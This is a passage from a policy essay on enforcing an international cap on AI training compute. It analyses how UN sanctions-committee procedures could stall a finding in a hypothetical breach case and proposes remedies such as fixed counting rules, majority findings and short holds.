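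Real training runs fall on both sides of that line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 per cent, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer model's developers reported a steady 21 per cent, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. The table applies these figures to the hypothetical run.

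| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Operations | Above the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Beam, including restarts | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 30% | The experts' low estimate | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 38% | Llama 3.1, low end | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 43% | Llama 3.1, high end | 1.003 × 10²⁶ | Yes, by 0.3% |
| 50% | The experts' high estimate | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 60% | Top of the usual range | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

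Two other questions could change the answer. The first is which number format the developer used. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and Erben and colleagues write that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed. If the experts assumed 16 bits and the developer used 8 throughout, the run would have broken the cap at a utilisation of only 21.4 per cent, although utilisation would probably be lower with 8-bit numbers.

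The other is recomputation. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Utilisation figures normally leave recomputation out. If it added the same proportion to a run at 30 per cent utilisation, that run would have taken 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations and broken the cap. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 chips whose utilisation was 26 per cent by one measure and 34 per cent by another, mainly because the first left out recomputation.

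### Where one member could stop the case

The accused state could have prevented the inspection by placing a hold on the experts' appointments in January 2027. That could have left the panel empty until July, as Russia's hold did with the Central African Republic panel. The run would have ended three months before then, giving the developer time to delete its logs.

If the state let the appointments through, it could still dispute the arithmetic by insisting on 30 per cent utilisation, leaving out recomputation, and arguing that no total is meaningful until the committee has agreed on a method. Russia and China argued this way about converting between tons and barrels in the North Korea committee. The argument would be stronger here, because AI developers have no standard utilisation figure comparable to the oil trade's standard conversion rates.

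The experts still have to write their report, and an honest one would give the whole range of estimates. A member could object to the report unless the experts moved the high estimate to a confidential annex, as apparently happened to the passages on Russia in the 2018 North Korea report. The public text would then describe evidence consistent with a run of 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be true but very misleading. Or the member could block publication, as Russia and China did with the Libya panel's interim report. Somebody would probably leak the high estimate, perhaps without the low one.

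Next, another government asks the committee to declare a breach. The accused state places a hold and asks for more evidence. The most useful evidence is the utilisation logs, which the accused state's own developer has. The 1267 Committee's rules would not stop a state from asking for evidence that only it could supply. After nine months the accused state objects, and the request to declare a breach fails.

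If the committee did declare a breach, it would still have to agree on a response, such as a ban on selling chips to the country. The accused state could block that too. The other members could take the matter to the Council, but a permanent member could veto a resolution there.

Two holds would use up most of two years. If the first delayed the experts' appointments until July 2027 and they reported in December, a request for a declaration could reach the committee in January 2028. A second hold could delay the decision until October 2028, when the accused state could object, 18 months after the run ended. It could do this without a seat if it had one reliable friend on the committee, as Pakistan had in China during the dispute over Masood Azhar.

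### Nine months at the current pace of AI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI thought the attack would take a person 20 hours.

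On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder test in every completed run. The test network had stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

The two results came less than eight months apart. A hold placed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April could still have been in force in December, with about a month left.

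AISI's estimates of the trend support the same conclusion. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. During a nine-month hold, capabilities would slightly more than double at the first rate and nearly quadruple at the second. The models of that spring were already ahead of the second rate.

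Other developers also catch up quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that during 2026, models anyone can download matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. A committee that took nine months could therefore rule on a model when anyone could download one about as capable. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

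Hacking is only one ability, and AISI turned off the safeguards for the December tests. These figures don't show how dangerous the hypothetical run was, but they suggest that time limits designed for sanctions on people and ships are a bad fit for AI. An asset freeze imposed nine months late still freezes whatever is left in the account, but an order to stop a training run is useless once the run is over, and by then the developer may have copied and deployed the model.

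### The High-Level Review of 2015

Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden launched a review of UN sanctions in May 2014. The United Nations published the resulting 150 recommendations in a compendium, the *High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions* (2015). It suggests separating technical work on sanctions from political work because the two "demand different approaches".

The review would leave the political work with the separate committees. This work includes relations with the states concerned, exemptions, listings and responses to non-compliance. The technical work is mainly telling customs officers, banks and others how to apply a travel ban or an asset freeze. The review proposed a standing Sanctions Technical Committee for this work, which would interpret each measure the same way for every sanctions regime. The new committee would also propose standard guidelines that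 the other committees could depart from only where a resolution required it.

The review treated gathering information and investigating as technical work that becomes political when the experts hand their report to the committee. Participants complained that this handover often went badly. Some states felt that committees did not give them a proper hearing on controversial findings. The experts said that these states then complained directly to them, and that the committees gave the experts no political support.

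An AI agreement could draw the same line between findings and responses. The experts would decide how many operations the run took and whether that was above the cap, and governments would decide how to respond. The review did not go this far, because it left the sanctions committees to act on what the experts found.

The technical committee it proposed would also not have helped much in the hypothetical case. Its members would be sanctions specialists from the missions of the 15 Council members, so they would take instructions from the same governments. The recommendation doesn't include a voting rule, and if the new committee worked by consensus, as is usual, the accused state's specialist could still block a method for counting operations.

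Australia sponsored a follow-up, the United Nations' *Achievements, challenges and opportunities resulting from the recommendations of the Compendium* (2017), which warned that requiring consensus on technical and procedural matters could cause "unnecessary politicization". New Zealand proposed that the Council review the practice "with a view to changing it". One permanent member, unnamed in the follow-up, disagreed with the whole review process and thought a 2006 report had already covered the issues.

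### Seven remedies

States could write different rules into a new agreement before any of them has a case to protect. The table lists the main options and how a determined state might evade each. The last column is inference, though most entries have a parallel in the sanctions committees.

| Remedy | What would change in this case | What the accused state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules fixed in advance | The experts would not need the committee to approve their method | Withhold the logs |
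| Automatic publication, with dissents | Both estimates would appear on a fixed date | Keep the panel empty |
| Findings by experts or by majority | One objection would not stop a finding | Put pressure on experts or voters |
| Reversed default | The finding would stand unless members rejected it | Appeal to a body that cannot decide |
| Barring the accused from deciding | The state would lose its own vote | Use an ally's vote |
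| Duties triggered by the finding | The state would owe its logs within days | Deny that the trigger applied |
| Short holds with public reasons | Nine months would become a few weeks | Object at once |

### Counting rules fixed in advance

The European Commission (2025) has already written rules for counting computing operations, in an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation. It counts all operations equally, whatever the number format, and may leave out recomputation and safety testing. It must include the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it later discarded.

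In the hypothetical case, these rules would settle the arguments about recomputation and number formats, but the experts, as outsiders, would still need a figure for utilisation. The Commission wrote the rules for developers, who know or can measure their own utilisation.

The Commission also lets a developer choose its own method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. An inspector could not use this margin unchanged. If the estimate had to exceed the cap even after subtracting 30 per cent, the experts would need an estimate of at least 1.43 × 10²⁶ operations. The run would reach that only at 61 per cent utilisation, just above the usual range, so the experts could hardly ever find this data centre in breach. An agreement that used a margin would need to specify which side it favoured, or set the cap lower to allow for the margin.

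It would work better for the agreement to set a default, such as 45 per cent utilisation, that applied unless the state produced logs showing something else. On that assumption, the run took 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeded the cap. If the true figure was 30 per cent, the state would have a strong reason to produce its logs. If it refused, the finding would stand. Any default is somewhat arbitrary (at 40 per cent the same run would be legal), but governments could choose it before they knew which states it would hurt.

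A developer could forge its logs, so the experts could check them by a second method. They would multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) active at each step and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trained on. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens gives 7.5 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree when all the information is available, and differ by at most a factor of two when some of it has to be guessed. But companies guard these details more closely than their utilisation, so even an innocent state might refuse the check for commercial reasons.

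The agreement could avoid the problem by capping chip time instead of operations. Inspectors would count the chips, look up their peak speed and multiply by the number of days. They would still have to show that the chips were working on one run, but nobody would argue about utilisation. But developers who learned to get more out of each chip could train larger models under the same cap.

Any such rule will also become outdated, and the Commission expects to revise its list of exclusions as the technology changes. Under consensus, one member could keep an obsolete rule in force because it suited that member's developers. Experts could instead propose updates that took effect unless a majority of members rejected them.

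### Publication with dissents attached

The High-Level Review offers a good model for writing a report. It recommended that experts discuss their draft conclusions with every state they intend to name and give it time to send more information. If the state still disagreed, the experts would include its position in the report. An AI agreement could add dissents by individual experts and a fixed publication date that no member could postpone.

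In the hypothetical case, the public would read that the run took between 7.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the state insisted on the lower figure but had not supplied its logs. That would be more informative than a leak or a report that omitted half the range.

Governments will reply that the report could give away the location of data centres, trade secrets or the identity of a whistleblower. The concern is serious, but the remedy is to redact those details, not to let each government block the report. The experts could redact them themselves, using categories set out in the agreement, which should not include the size of the run.

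Publishing an uncertain result could also provoke an attack. MIRI's November draft allows a state to bomb a data centre on "credible evidence" of forbidden training, and a frightened government might treat the high estimate as enough. This is mostly a reason not to allow such attacks. A leak could cause the same panic, and would probably not include the accused state's reply.

Even if publication were automatic, experts could still soften a draft so that the committee would reappoint them. Longer, non-renewable terms would help prevent this.

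### Findings by experts or by majority

If the experts made the finding themselves, the accused state might well win. Suppose every utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent is equally likely. The chance that utilisation was above 42.9 per cent is then about 36 per cent. If the agreement required a breach to be more likely than not, the experts would have to conclude that they had not established one.

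That would be the right result on this evidence. Removing one member's power to block a finding does not mean that more states will be found guilty, and the accused state should be told this before it rejects the idea. But the agreement would have to set the standard of proof, because a panel applying the OPCW team's standard of "reasonable grounds" to a 36 per cent chance could decide either way in good faith.

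Experts can also be wrong or biased, and governments chose them. The usual alternative is a majority vote by governments, as at the IAEA. In this case, members would mostly vote on utilisation according to their alliances, so eight of the 15 could declare a breach that the evidence did not support, or clear an ally whose run was plainly too large.

Majorities are better suited to deciding whether to accept the experts' work. A large majority, say ten of the 15 members, could send a finding back for a stated error but could not replace its number with their own. This would protect a state from a badly flawed report without letting it and one ally suppress a sound one.

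### A reversed default

The rule that ten members must agree to send a finding back already reverses the default, because the finding stands if they do nothing. The same principle could be used to fill an empty panel, with the UN's proposed names taking effect after 30 days unless a majority rejected them.

A mistaken finding would also take effect automatically, so a state could lose access to chips because inspectors had guessed its utilisation wrongly. The default should therefore cover only steps that are easy to reverse, such as declaring the finding official or extending an inspection. Heavy penalties could still require a vote by members.

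The drafters would also have to stop an appeal from suspending a finding indefinitely, as appeals can at the World Trade Organization. An AI agreement could specify that a finding stays in force during an appeal, and that the appeal fails if nobody rules on it within, say, 60 days.

### Barring the accused from deciding

Letting a state vote on its own guilt is hard to defend. The UN Charter's abstention rule, Article 27(3), does not cover sanctions and has nearly fallen out of use. It also binds only parties to a dispute, and a state could deny being one. An AI agreement would therefore need its own abstention rule for any state whose territory or companies the experts had named.

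The rule would achieve little by itself. If both the accuser and the accused had to leave the room, 13 members would remain, and under consensus any one of them could block the finding as a favour to the accused. Under majority voting, the accused state's single vote would rarely matter anyway.

Still, the rule is worth having alongside majority voting. It would make a close result easier to defend and avoid the awkwardness of a state on the committee asking itself for evidence.

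### Duties triggered by the finding

An AI agreement could have the experts' estimate trigger several duties, with heavier duties for stronger evidence. The North Korea oil cap worked similarly, with a UN official's notice triggering a single duty.

| What the experts report | What the state must do, without a vote |
|---|---|
| The high estimate is above 10²⁶ | Preserve its records and hand over the logs within 14 days |
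| The state has not handed over usable logs | Allow inspectors to stay and start no large run without them |
| The low estimate is above 10²⁶ | Switch off the chips until the committee or a court of appeal decides |

Only the first duty would apply at the start of the hypothetical case. That duty would also give an innocent state a quick way to clear itself. If the state could show that about 4,300 of the 30,000 chips had run other work throughout the 90 days, even the high estimate would fall below the cap.

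The third duty would be technically practical. In *How to Catch a GPU*, the fallback when inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing is to switch them off and continuously check that they stay off.

A rival could exploit the first duty to pry into legitimate projects. At 50 per cent utilisation, 30,000 chips reach the cap in 77 days, so almost any large data centre could trigger the duty. The best protection is to keep the duty light and let only the inspectors see the logs. Such a duty is also a reasonable demand on anyone operating a site that could break the agreement in less than three months.

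Under the oil cap, nobody was responsible for estimating how much fuel was smuggled. An AI agreement should therefore name the official who announces the estimate that serves as the trigger, and forbid the committee to postpone the announcement.

### Short holds with public reasons

A ministry may have to consult its own engineers before it can judge an estimate of utilisation, and 14 days may be too short for a country with few AI specialists. One hold of two weeks, renewable once with the consent of a majority, would probably be enough for most members that really need more time. If new evidence turned up later, the experts could correct the finding.

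A short time limit would not make the accused state agree. Where consensus still applied, the state would object after two weeks instead of nine months. That would still help, because the other governments could go to the Council or act on their own eight months sooner.

Publishing the reasons would help too, if the rule required the state to describe the evidence that would change its mind. In this case, it would have to write something like "utilisation logs for January to March". The inspectors could then ask for those logs, and everyone would notice if the state refused to provide them. A government can always think of a new reason, as China did over Azhar, but doing so is more embarrassing when the old one has been published.

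### Where fact and judgment cannot be separated

The experts can count chips, but they cannot decide from the physical evidence alone what counts as one training run. Suppose the developer shows that it trained two models for 45 days each and then merged them. At 50 per cent utilisation, each took 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer would add the two together and get 1.2 × 10²⁶, which would be a breach. Erben and colleagues, in a study written to help apply the same EU law, recommend counting only the largest of the merged models, which would give 5.8 × 10²⁵ and no breach.

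Both rules have a sensible argument behind them. Adding the operations together prevents a developer from splitting a large run into legal pieces. Erben and colleagues doubt that merging creates new abilities the way a single larger run might, though they admit their rule could let someone hide operations. Governments can choose between these rules in advance, but developers will keep inventing methods nobody anticipated. An expert who applies an old rule to a new method is partly making policy.

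The seriousness of a breach is even harder to turn into a technical question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that small differences in computation tend to go with small differences in performance. A run 0.3 per cent over the cap is unlikely to be noticeably more dangerous than one just under it. Whether to punish the state depends on whether it exceeded the cap on purpose, whether it told the truth, and what the model can do. The experts can supply evidence on all three, but governments will have to decide how much each matters.

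So findings and responses will overlap. The agreement could reduce the overlap by letting the experts answer only narrow questions, such as how many chips ran, for how long, and how many operations that makes under the written rules. Where the rules did not cover a case, the experts would report the total under each plausible reading and let the members choose. The members should choose by majority, since under consensus the accused state would hold out for a reading it liked.

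### Whether powerful states would join

The countries with the most AI chips would be the most likely to face such a finding, and an agreement without them would be nearly worthless. The United States rejects centralised international control of AI, and no government has publicly accepted rules like these for its own training runs, so what follows is inference.

Powerful states would probably accept the counting rules most easily, because each would want to know what its rivals were allowed to do, and a formula applies to everyone. They would also give up little by accepting short holds and printed dissents. They would be much more reluctant to let experts declare a breach. I expect automatic orders to switch off chips would be the first thing they cut from a draft.

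Permanent members might more easily accept losing the power to block a finding if responses stayed under political control and they kept their veto over Council sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention is only a partial precedent. The OPCW's investigation team can blame a state without the consent of any permanent member, but Russia and China voted against giving it that power, its mandate covers only Syria, and it has not yet accused a permanent member.

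The weakness of this bargain is that a powerful state could break the cap and suffer no UN penalty, even if a public report disclosed the breach. But other governments could still refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking equipment, and having the same official estimate would make it easier for them to act together. Fear of a rival might also persuade a powerful state to sign. If the United States and China each suspected the other of secret training, each would gain a finding that the other could not block, but would have to accept that it could not block a finding about itself.

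Both would probably try to keep control over the choice of experts. Other governments should resist this more than anything else in the negotiation. If a state can keep the panel empty, nobody will count the chips, and the state won't need to block the report, dispute the arithmetic or veto the penalty.
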